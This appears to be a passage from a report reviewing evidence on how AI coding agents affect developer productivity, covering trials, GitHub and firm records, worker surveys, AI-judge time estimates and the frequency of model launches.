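Comparisons on fixed tasks are easier to organise. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an industrial comparison, developers with an agent were no faster on any first-day task than those without AI. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished after 14 and 26 minutes. Checks also found 25 violations in the agent-assisted solutions and 11 in the others. With so few developers, one or two people's skills could account for much of the difference, but the results are still a reminder that agents don't speed up all technical work.

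### Randomising between models

A trial that compares two models doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR's November 2026 pilot compared Claude Fable 5 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). METR found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Counting only active time also avoids confusion about hours when an agent works alone.

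This is the most direct evidence so far that a newer model can make a large difference to people who already use AI. But it covers a single task whose result is easy to check, so a team that mostly handles unclear requests and code review shouldn't expect a 1.8-fold gain.

A larger experiment on other professional work found much slower progress. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing a test comparing two product versions and making presentation slides. Experienced professionals judged the results, and participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 for a good one.

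Access to any of the models raised basic earnings from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, because people finished more quickly. The average grade rose by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But each year of model progress reduced the time per task by only 8%, so people could complete about 9% more tasks in the same hours. By comparison, METR's time horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023.

The yearly gain was 10.7% for analysis and writing, but only 4.8% for tasks that required several steps with other software, and that 4.8% isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Merali attributes 56% of the overall gain to greater computing power in training and the rest to better methods. That split is uncertain because the estimated effect of computing power isn't statistically distinguishable from zero either. An earlier experiment with 300 translators, in Merali (2024), also titled *Scaling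 Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that a tenfold increase in computing power made them 12.3% faster, about twice the later estimate for the other professions.

Merali's most surprising result is that people using stronger models did not produce better work. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7 for quality. People using AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong, even though the best models scored above 6 on their own. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. If reviewers on a software team rewrite good code to suit their own habits, a better model may likewise do little to improve the finished product.

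The 8% figure isn't a good forecast for coding agents. Participants could only exchange text with a chatbot, so the experiment didn't include the tools that let an agent run and correct its own work. The tasks were also short enough that reading and checking could easily limit the saving. Merali places the group without AI at the start of the time scale, so the yearly figure may partly reflect the benefit of having any model at all.

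The team of ten could randomise its own issues between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and its developers would have little reason to withhold any from the trial. But if the team's tasks vary as much as those in METR's first trial, it would need about 1,300 of them to distinguish a 7% gain in speed from no gain. At two hours each, they would take up half the team's working time for a quarter. A 1.8-fold gain would probably be detectable within a few dozen tasks.

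## Records of real software work in firms and on GitHub

GitHub and companies' own systems already record every commit, pull request and software release, so researchers can follow thousands of developers without asking anyone to give up AI. The records also cover stages after coding that most trials don't. But the tools weren't assigned at random, so differences in output between developers who use AI and those who don't may have other causes.

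### Comparing developers before and after they adopt AI

An event study numbers weeks from each developer's first week with a tool, so week 0 can fall on a different date for each person. The researcher averages all the developers' output in each week before and after week 0. If output is level beforehand and then jumps, the tool may be the cause.

Output also changes with the season, deadlines and company policy. A difference-in-differences design removes such changes by subtracting the change in a comparison group's output. Suppose adopters go from 10 commits a week to 16, while similar developers without the tool go from 10 to 12. The tool's estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 commits a week, or 40% of the starting level.

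Comparing adopters with non-adopters assumes that, without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This matters because early adopters are rarely typical. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where early adopters submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI.

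The main threat to both designs is that people adopt tools when they are about to be busy. A developer who starts a big project on Monday may install a coding agent the same day, and would have written more code that month even without it. Steady output before adoption doesn't rule this out, because the project and the use of the tool start at the same time.

### From commits to software releases

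Demirer and colleagues tried to address this problem in a study of more than 100,000 developers on public GitHub projects. They matched each adopter with someone who had been about as active in the preceding weeks and submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier, so both were in an active spell.

They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI on private projects, which would hide some of the gain. Developers who still avoided AI in 2025 might also have been less productive in other ways, which would exaggerate the gain. However, comparing across years means that anything else that changed between them can also affect the estimate.

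As a further check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. In the first week after adoption, commits rose by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker, which suggests that people do adopt tools in busy spells. Most of the rise disappeared within about five weeks. After 21 to 30 weeks, commits were still up 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect, and 23% for Docker, which may help people work faster.

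Over the same weeks, agents that work beside the developer raised commits by 109%, far more than busy spells could explain. The 36% rise with autocomplete is closer to the Docker figure, but randomized company trials of Copilot found a gain of about 26%, so much of the autocomplete rise is probably real.

The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the three generations of tools.

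| Output | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Agent working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Software releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues round the sums to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The pass-through from commits to releases is therefore 30/180, or about a sixth. The 30% includes no separate estimate for agents working alone, because such agents couldn't release a project themselves.

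The researchers attribute the shrinkage to the human work between stages, such as reviewing changes and fitting them together. Their low estimate of the elasticity of substitution reflects this pattern. Verbose AI code can explain some of the very large rise in lines of code, but not why releases grow so much less than commits. Agents working alone are an exception. They increase pull requests more than commits because they submit pull requests themselves. If AI takes over later stages too, more of the gain may reach users.

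The 180% adds together three gains from different people in different years, so the researchers didn't measure it in any single group. Each gain is also an average of individual percentages, which gives a lot of weight to developers who make few commits. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 13%. Among the most active quarter of developers, who made over 20 commits a week, the three gains were 21%, 62% and 7%. These add up to 90%, which is probably a better guide for a team of full-time professionals.

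The release figure is less reliable than the commit figure. It covers only the small minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among those who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% or less among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's agent that works beside the developer. Releases also rose gradually, so 30 weeks may be too short to see the full effect.

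A count of releases can also miss progress. A team that releases a new version every month will still release three a quarter if each one has twice as many useful features as before. The 30% figure is therefore good evidence that releases lag behind code, but it could understate the growth in finished software.

### More new apps, but no more use

Software that reaches an app store has passed every stage in the table. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data on new apps from four marketplaces and found that releases had either sped up or stopped declining in three of them.

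| Marketplace | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after a long decline) | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |

The fourth, SourceForge, is an older site for desktop software, and it showed no acceleration. The growth on Chrome began in 2024, before coding agents were common, so they can't fully explain it.

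To measure use, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. If the extra apps had attracted extra users, this total should have risen. It didn't rise on any of the marketplaces. Apple's and Google's totals were roughly stable from 2024 to 2025, and Chrome's continued an earlier fall.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the extra apps may not be very good. AI makes apps easier to publish, but people still have to test and polish them and find out what users want. Easier coding may also lead people to build apps that nobody would have thought worth the effort before. The second is that the apps may be as good as earlier ones but users may not find them, because people have limited attention and search rankings and recommendations can promote only so many new apps. The data are consistent with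 both explanations. They also cover only about a year of agent-era apps, so use may increase later.

A third possibility is that people switched to niche apps that suit them better, so total use stayed the same but users were happier. The researchers reject this because a growing share of new apps has almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. That argument isn't conclusive, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least 10 ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach 10 still rises by a third. Some of those apps could be useful to the few people who found them.

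Discovery should be less of an obstacle for a team with existing customers than for someone publishing a new app, because the team's customers already use the product and may be waiting for particular features.

### What reached output in 718 firms

Most commercial code never appears on public GitHub. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which helps employers track their engineering teams' activity. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes, progress on issues and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

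Researchers compared firms that adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This partly prevents developers' busy spells from skewing the results. A firm usually has to complete security checks, legal approval and a pilot before its developers get a tool, and how long that takes has little to do with any one developer's workload.

| Output | Gain after firms adopt AI assistants | Gain after firms adopt AI agents |
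|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12%, not significant | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5%, not significant | 23% |
| Issues and larger projects completed | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Chen and Stratton find smaller gains in code than those on GitHub, probably because they count everyone at a firm that adopts a tool, including people who rarely open it. Their figures may therefore be more useful to a manager who buys licences for a whole team.

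The last row of the table covers resolved issues, which are much closer to finished software than pull requests are. In these firms, an issue counts as resolved once the work is running in the live product. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. Issues might have become bigger, which would hide a gain, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

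They trace the missing gain to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents therefore give reviewers more changes to read and more problems to sort out in each.

The result is consistent with agents raising output by anywhere from zero to 12%, so up to roughly half of the 23% gain in pull requests could have carried through to output at this stage. Producing the same output with fewer engineers would also be a productivity gain. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but they couldn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% for engineers.

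### Merged pull requests at two companies

Two company studies from 2026 seem more encouraging. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* examines tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. They could generally use GitHub's Copilot CLI, but only certain divisions and individuals had access to Claude Code. Developers direct both agents by typing commands in a terminal.

The researchers took active engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without it. They formed ten comparison groups from colleagues who never used the tools. They then used 461 days of earlier data to model how the adopters' output moved with that of the ten groups, and projected the adopters' output to the end of April. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than projected, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

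The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found a change of −1%, so the statistical model doesn't seem to produce false gains. This check can't rule out that adopters had a busier spring than their colleagues. All these engineers could already use Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to older AI tools.

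A second comparison follows the same engineer from week to week. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more when they used one on at least five. Busy spells are a severe problem for this comparison, because someone on holiday neither uses an agent nor merges code, while someone with a deadline may do a lot of both. The researchers call this result an association.

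The other company, which He and colleagues studied, sells online software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and put no limit on their use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company met its target, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But much of this rise also appeared among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. After allowing for that, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by about 12% when a developer first used it and by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

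He et al. found little sign that developers responded to an order to merge more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests in general. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The longer changes could still be wordier rather than more useful.

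The gain was 44% in code bases created since 2022. In older ones, it was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experts down on large, mature projects. Money wasn't a constraint either. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case, so other teams may not do as well.

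### Does more merging contradict the bottleneck?

Neither company study measured software releases or completed issues. Microsoft's 24% gain is close to the 23% gain in pull requests that Chen and Stratton found after firms adopted agents, which came with no clear rise in completed issues. The Microsoft result therefore doesn't contradict the bottleneck account, because it measures a stage before issues are completed or software is released. Merging is still closer to users than writing code or opening a pull request.

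The doubling at the other company is a harder test, because merging comes after review. If reviewers had kept examining every change as carefully as before and had no more time to do it, the company couldn't have merged twice as many. He and colleagues' records show how it managed:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
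| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments. The company therefore relieved the bottleneck mainly by having people review each pull request less thoroughly.

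Careful review remained slow. Among changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak in 2025 and about 73 hours in 2026. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. Chen and Stratton's account predicts such delays for changes that people still read properly.

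Although less review could let more bad code through, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) didn't rise. After adjusting for developers being busier overall, the researchers also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, and their share stayed low partly because there were so many more pull requests.

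The two results are consistent if review is a limit that a company can choose to relax. Suppose the team of ten reviews 50 pull requests a week, at an hour each. If an agent raises the number to 62 or 63, reviewers can spend another 12.5 hours a week, cut each review to 48 minutes, leave some changes to an AI reviewer or let the queue grow. The count of merged changes looks best if reviewers hurry or leave the work to AI, whether or not customers benefit. A manager who forecasts merged changes should therefore also forecast how many of them a person will have read.

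### Why the headline figures are hard to compare

The gains in these records range from almost nothing to 1,628%, yet nearly all the studies can be right. Demirer et al.'s highest and lowest figures for agents that work alongside the developer, 741% and 20%, describe the same kind of adopters over the same period. The data in He et al. support a gain of 12%, 46% or a doubling, depending on whether the question is about the first months of use, later use or the whole company's growth.

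Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and reports on coding assistants and found 187 different measures. Researchers measured even task completion time in many ways. Some timed people directly, in anything from seconds to hours. Others asked developers to estimate a percentage saving, rate their agreement with a statement or describe the effect in an interview. The tasks could be invented exercises or real work, and whole jobs or parts of them. Wittig and colleagues conclude that such results often show only whether time went up or down.

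Measures with similar names can also cover different stages. Time to merge can be days longer than time to approval, because an approved pull request may wait to be merged. For time to review or approval, the reviewed studies reported one significant increase, one significant decrease and one unclear result.

Some questionnaires can barely detect harm because they are built from statements such as "AI improves my productivity". A developer who disagrees could mean either that AI makes no difference or that it slows them down.

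The circumstances of the work matter too, but researchers report them unevenly. In the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors that might have influenced the results, such as experience and task difficulty. Twenty-one of the 44 came from METR's first trial, and the typical paper discussed only one. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a 20% gain in one study and a 20% loss in another reflect different tools, people or tasks.

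A headline figure such as "agents raise output by 24%" is of little use to the team of ten until it knows the stage of work, the comparison group and the period. A much more useful version is "active engineers who already had AI in their editors merged 24% more pull requests over four months after adding command-line agents." The team would still need its own estimate of how many extra merges lead to something customers want.

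### What the records leave out

The largest gap in these records is data on quality. Reverts and quick fixes reveal only faults that someone notices soon and traces to a particular change. A billing fix that works today but duplicates the tax rules in a second file would count as a success in all these records, until the rules change a year later and someone updates only one copy. The study by He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code was to maintain, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

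Public records also miss internal software, which has no public code or downloads. GitHub's internal data from November 2025 show that Demirer and colleagues' method, which relies on public records, identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, though it captured 73% of those people's use of it. Chen and Stratton's firm records cover private code, but a completed issue doesn't show whether anyone found the result valuable. Design work, meetings and helping colleagues mostly leave no trace in a code base.

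The records also cover too little time to show slow changes in how teams work. The Microsoft study follows adopters for under four months, and Demirer et al. follow them for 30 weeks. He et al. point out that earlier investments in computers paid off only after companies had reorganised their work and trained their staff. If the same is true of AI, early estimates would be too low. They could also be too high. If people stop reading much of the code they merge, fewer of them will understand the product when something serious breaks, and the harm may not appear for years.

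All the data on developers' work end by April 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and they mostly compare work before and after people adopt a type of tool. The team of ten already uses an agent with Fable 5.1, so it has presumably had much of the gain from adopting one. Its own records since it adopted the agent are a better starting point for next quarter's forecast, provided it counts completed issues and review time as well as merged changes.

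## What workers report and what AI judges estimate

Asking workers is the quickest way to learn about new tools, and almost the only way to learn how much they value the resulting work. In a newer method, language models act as judges, reading finished work and estimating how long a person would have needed to produce it unaided. Neither method measures what the same workers would have done without AI.

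### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They reported a median speed uplift of 3x. METR asked about value uplift in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. For one of these questions, respondents also estimated their uplift in March 2025 and forecast it for March 2027. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026, and 2.5x for March 2027.

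In one value question, people estimate how many months they would have needed, without AI, "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". Someone who answers two months has a value uplift of 2. In a separate study, METR asked some of its staff at the end of the day to consider "all the work you did with Claude Code today" and answer a question about speed: "how many times faster did you complete them with claude code than without?"

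People answer the speed question for a fixed list of tasks, but when answering the value question they can imagine having done other work without AI. In METR's example, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed uplift is 156/40 = 3.9. But if the website is worth as much as eight hours of the academic's usual work, the value uplift is (36 + 8)/40 = 1.1.

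METR expected a larger gap between the speed and value answers than it found. People often think in terms of speed even when a question is about value, so some respondents may have estimated speed when asked about value, which would make the value answers too high.

Answers to the different value questions were also inconsistent. One question was what fraction of the value people would have produced without AI. Anyone who said two months on the first question should have said about a half here, but the actual answers differed considerably. METR expected higher numbers when it asked how many AI-free copies of a worker the team would need, but didn't clearly find them. The range of 1.4 to 2 therefore partly reflects how people read the questions.

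### Reasons to doubt the answers

METR surveyed people it could easily reach, mostly through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. If heavier users were also more likely to answer, the median reported gains are too high for technical workers in general.

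METR leans weakly towards thinking its own staff's low answers were closer to the truth, because the staff knew that what participants believed in its first trial differed from what was measured. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may be less suited to AI.

METR also checked the seven respondents who reported a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions. It examined public output from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Another two described agents doing things that METR doubts agents can do. One probably had agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thinks this person gained more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Seven extreme answers hardly affect a median, but the check shows that people can misjudge their gains badly even when they describe their work in detail.

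The typical respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that they find the tools useful. METR considers this weak evidence because Claude estimated the salaries, some respondents offered more than their entire salary, and employers rather than workers receive most of the extra value.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about their productivity several times. The reported uplift rose from 1.5 to about 4 in seven months, but the respondents and the questions also changed between surveys.

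| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they got done in the same time | Mean 1.5 |
| Early 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| March 2026 | 130 people in research teams | Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI | Median about 4 |

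Anthropic (2025) recruited about half of the first group through posts on internal channels and the rest by messaging people in 20 teams. These respondents also recalled a gain of 20% for a year earlier. The company warns that they may have exaggerated because their answers weren't anonymous. The first question in the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asks for the respondent's name.

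The questionnaire offered bands such as "40-60% more done in the same time", and the top band was anything over 100%. Respondents with uplifts of 2.1 and 4 had to choose the same answer, so this form couldn't have recorded the median of March 2026. Fourteen percent of respondents chose the top band. If Anthropic counted their gain as 100% when it averaged 300%, the overall mean should have been 78% instead of 50%. Some of the later rise could come from removing that ceiling.

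One person could move the result of the second survey. If only one of the 16 respondents reported the highest gain, 700%, leaving that person out lowers the mean uplift from 2.5 to about 2.2. Yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge how far Opus 4.6 could automate research, because the model had already saturated most of the relevant tests.

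Anthropic first published the third survey's result without the wording of the question. Redwood Research objected that "productivity uplift" could mean at least four things, including how much slower last week's work would have been without AI and how many extra staff would be as useful as AI. Anthropic later explained that the estimate concerned the kinds of projects people would have worked on with or without AI. That wording should exclude a hobby app, but not a barely useful dashboard for a project already under way.

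Anthropic expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat below 4, and its merged code suggests the same. Kwa (2026) puts the increase in code per person at 5.8-fold for the first quarter of 2026. If half of working time is spent on coding and the elasticity is 1, that implies an uplift of √5.8, or 2.4. To reach 4, AI would also have to make all other work, including meetings and deciding what to try next, about 2.8 times as fast. That seems too large a speedup, since Anthropic said most of its acceleration was in engineering rather than research judgement.

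Early claims about a new model also tend to weaken when checked. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. In another survey, one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that even this number would fall once it clarified the question with respondents, as it had for the previous model.

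### How an AI judge estimates unaided time

METR's transcript study covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026, by seven of its technical staff. The method compares two times for each person on each day:

1. One model shortens each transcript but keeps the code changes.
2. A second model works out which requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer would need to produce that output without AI. Failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents count as zero.
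3. To find the time people actually spent, METR counts the 10-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. It counts a period once even if several agents were running.
4. The unaided time divided by the actual time is the time savings factor.

If someone typed messages in 12 such periods, or two hours in total, and the judge estimated the output at eight hours of work, the factor would be 8/2 = 4. The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

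Anthropic had already applied a similar idea to 100,000 conversations. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, people worked roughly 80% faster on tasks that would otherwise have taken about 90 minutes. If that means they took 80% less time, the speedup was fivefold.

METR compared its AI judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. The judge's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. The judge couldn't detect when a later session undid the work of an earlier one, and it tended to count a session as successful when the user just left. Several staff also estimated the factor by which AI helped them over a few days, and every answer was below the judge's central estimate. So people who overrate AI's help can still give lower figures than an AI judge.

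METR calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on uplift. Even with an accurate judge, it could overstate uplift because the transcripts contain only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, including some they would never have done by hand. METR looked at eight pull requests from one staff member, who said that about three and a half of them wouldn't have existed without AI. Those accounted for 47% of the estimated time to do all eight unaided. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without AI.

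The saving also applies to only part of the day. If a researcher spends four hours in meetings and four hours on work that Claude Code makes four times faster, the day's tasks would have taken 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5. If the day was split the same way before AI, those old tasks would now take five hours instead of eight, so the uplift under Amdahl's law is only 1.6.

Counting active periods can overstate or understate the time a person spends. A single short message adds ten minutes, but half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing adds nothing. The factor may therefore be much too high for people who review carefully.

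### Long days in OpenAI's Codex repository

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the code would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and split the hours equally among the days on which the author had recorded commits. It then added up the hours for each contributor-day, meaning a day on which one of 41 core contributors worked.

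| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 unaided hours | At least 24 unaided hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

If the estimates are right, AI almost certainly made a large difference on the days counted in the last column, because nobody could do 24 hours of unaided work in a day. The rise from 2% to 8% starts from an unreliable figure, since 2% of 101 days is only two days. The later quarters are more informative and show a larger rise, from about 1% in late 2025 to 8%.

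The three models ranked the pull requests by size in nearly the same order, but for the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Errors in scale change the share above a fixed limit such as 24 hours. If the true times are twice the estimates, the share for the second quarter of 2026 is about 25%, and if they are half the estimates, it is below 8%. Dividing hours by commit dates can also create artificially long days, because an engineer who works on a change for a week but commits on only two days is credited with all the work on those two days.

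These figures are an upper bound on the time saved, because OpenAI's engineers would have built less or found a simpler design if they had been coding by hand. A long change also isn't necessarily valuable. The study shows that people who build a coding agent for a living merge far more code on their best days than they did in 2025, but 92% of their days were below the 24-hour mark.

### Whether users notice a new model

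None of these estimates separates the effect of one model release from everything else that changes at work. Taken literally, Anthropic's surveys imply that Mythos Preview made staff 4/2.5 = 1.6 times as productive as Opus 4.6 had. That is close to the 1.8-fold speedup in METR's randomised comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, which covered a single research task. But the two surveys worded their questions differently, and 16 people answered one and 130 the other, so the agreement could easily be luck.

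Anthropic also tracks the share of Claude Code sessions that succeed without the user correcting the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, that share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A developer would surely notice a change that large. However, another Claude model judges success, and users who check less will also correct less.

Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, compared Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on 2,837 of one user's own tasks. The newer model produced about 2.5 times as much output text per task and used tools 44% more often. Of 529 statistical comparisons between the models, 21 remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, about 26 would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. Christie knew which model was running, which could have affected the choice of tasks and instructions. A user may well also notice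 that a model writes more without getting more work done with it.

Developers' satisfaction with a tool is also an unreliable guide to how much time it saves them. For *Beyond the Commit* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot and received 2,989 responses. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, about 60% said the tool saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied despite reporting savings of half an hour a week or less, and over 100 who reported saving more than two hours were neutral or unhappy. Developers can therefore be enthusiastic about a new release even when their output barely changes.

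The team of ten could test its own impressions by hiding the model's name. Each morning, someone would randomly assign each developer Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2. In the evening, the developers would guess which one they had used and estimate how much time it saved. Ten days would give 100 guesses. If around 50 are right, the developers can't tell the models apart, while 60 or more would be hard to explain by luck. At least the time estimates wouldn't depend on what people had read about the launch.

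### Other professions

Asking only about speed may miss how AI helps many people. The Decoder's *Claude survey* describes answers from 81,000 Claude users, a sample strongly biased towards people who already like AI. Among those who described a specific effect on their productivity, 48% said they could do new kinds of work and 40% said they worked faster. Anthropic mentions a delivery driver who was using Claude to start an online shop. The shop could change the driver's life, but it wouldn't speed up deliveries, so a forecast of output in the driver's current job should leave it out.

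### Whether a steady bias leaves the trend usable

If people always overstate their uplift by the same factor, that factor cancels when a forecaster compares two dates. METR's medians of 1.3 and 2 imply that value uplift grew by 54% in a year. If every answer is 1.4 times the true value, the true figures are 0.93 and 1.43, and the growth is still 54%. Likewise, an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

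Some evidence suggests that Anthropic staff overestimate their uplift by a steady factor. By Kwa's method, code output implies an uplift of 1.6 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.4 in the first quarter of 2026. The surveys about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gave 2.5 and 4, which are about 1.6 and 1.7 times as high. However, this match depends on when staff answered the Opus 4.6 survey. If they answered in early 2026, as they may have, their estimate of 2.5 is barely above the 2.4 implied by that quarter's code.

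The evidence from trials is less reassuring, because the error in developers' estimates has already changed direction once. They underestimated the help they got from Copilot in 2022 and overestimated their tools in early 2025. The error could also grow as the tools improve. Faster agents let people do more work that they would never have done by hand, which raises their answers about speed more than it raises value. Kwa also expects people's poor choices about how to spend their time to matter more at higher levels of uplift. But people may give more modest estimates after hearing about the gap between belief and measurement, as perhaps happened at METR.

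Even moderate changes in the bias have a large effect on estimated growth. If people overstated their uplift by a factor of 1.2 in March 2025 and 1.5 in March 2026, the true figures would be 1.08 and 1.33, and growth would be 23% instead of 54%. If the factors were reversed, growth would be 92%.

A further weakness of METR's series is that the same people gave all three figures in one sitting. Anyone convinced that AI had improved a lot would naturally put a lower number on the past. The recalled 1.3 does match what developers in METR's first trial believed in early 2025, so people seem to remember their old beliefs fairly well. But that trial measured a slowdown, so the starting point of the trend was probably wrong for at least some kinds of work.

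Changes in people's mood don't affect AI judges' scores, and Epoch AI used the same three models as judges for every quarter. The models' bias can still change if the code they score changes. Epoch AI told them not to judge difficulty by length alone, but a feature that nobody needed still counts in full, and agents probably make such features more common.

The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that value uplift rose in the year to March 2026, but they don't measure how much it rose. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who expected a value uplift of 2.5 for March 2027 report it then. It also suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, at a price they name in advance, so that their answers have consequences.

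## Model releases: how often they come and what followed them

New coding models come out so often that one more launch is weak evidence that developers will soon finish more work. How weak depends on the base rate, or how often launches would happen whether or not anyone's work improved. From January 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched general-purpose or coding models at least 47 times, or about twice a month.

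### Counting the launches

The count follows three rules:

- A model counts from the day any paying customer can use it. GPT-5.6 counts from 9 July 2026, not from 26 June, when OpenAI announced a limited preview in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview doesn't count, because customers needed an invitation.
- Models that a company launches on the same day or on consecutive days count as one launch.
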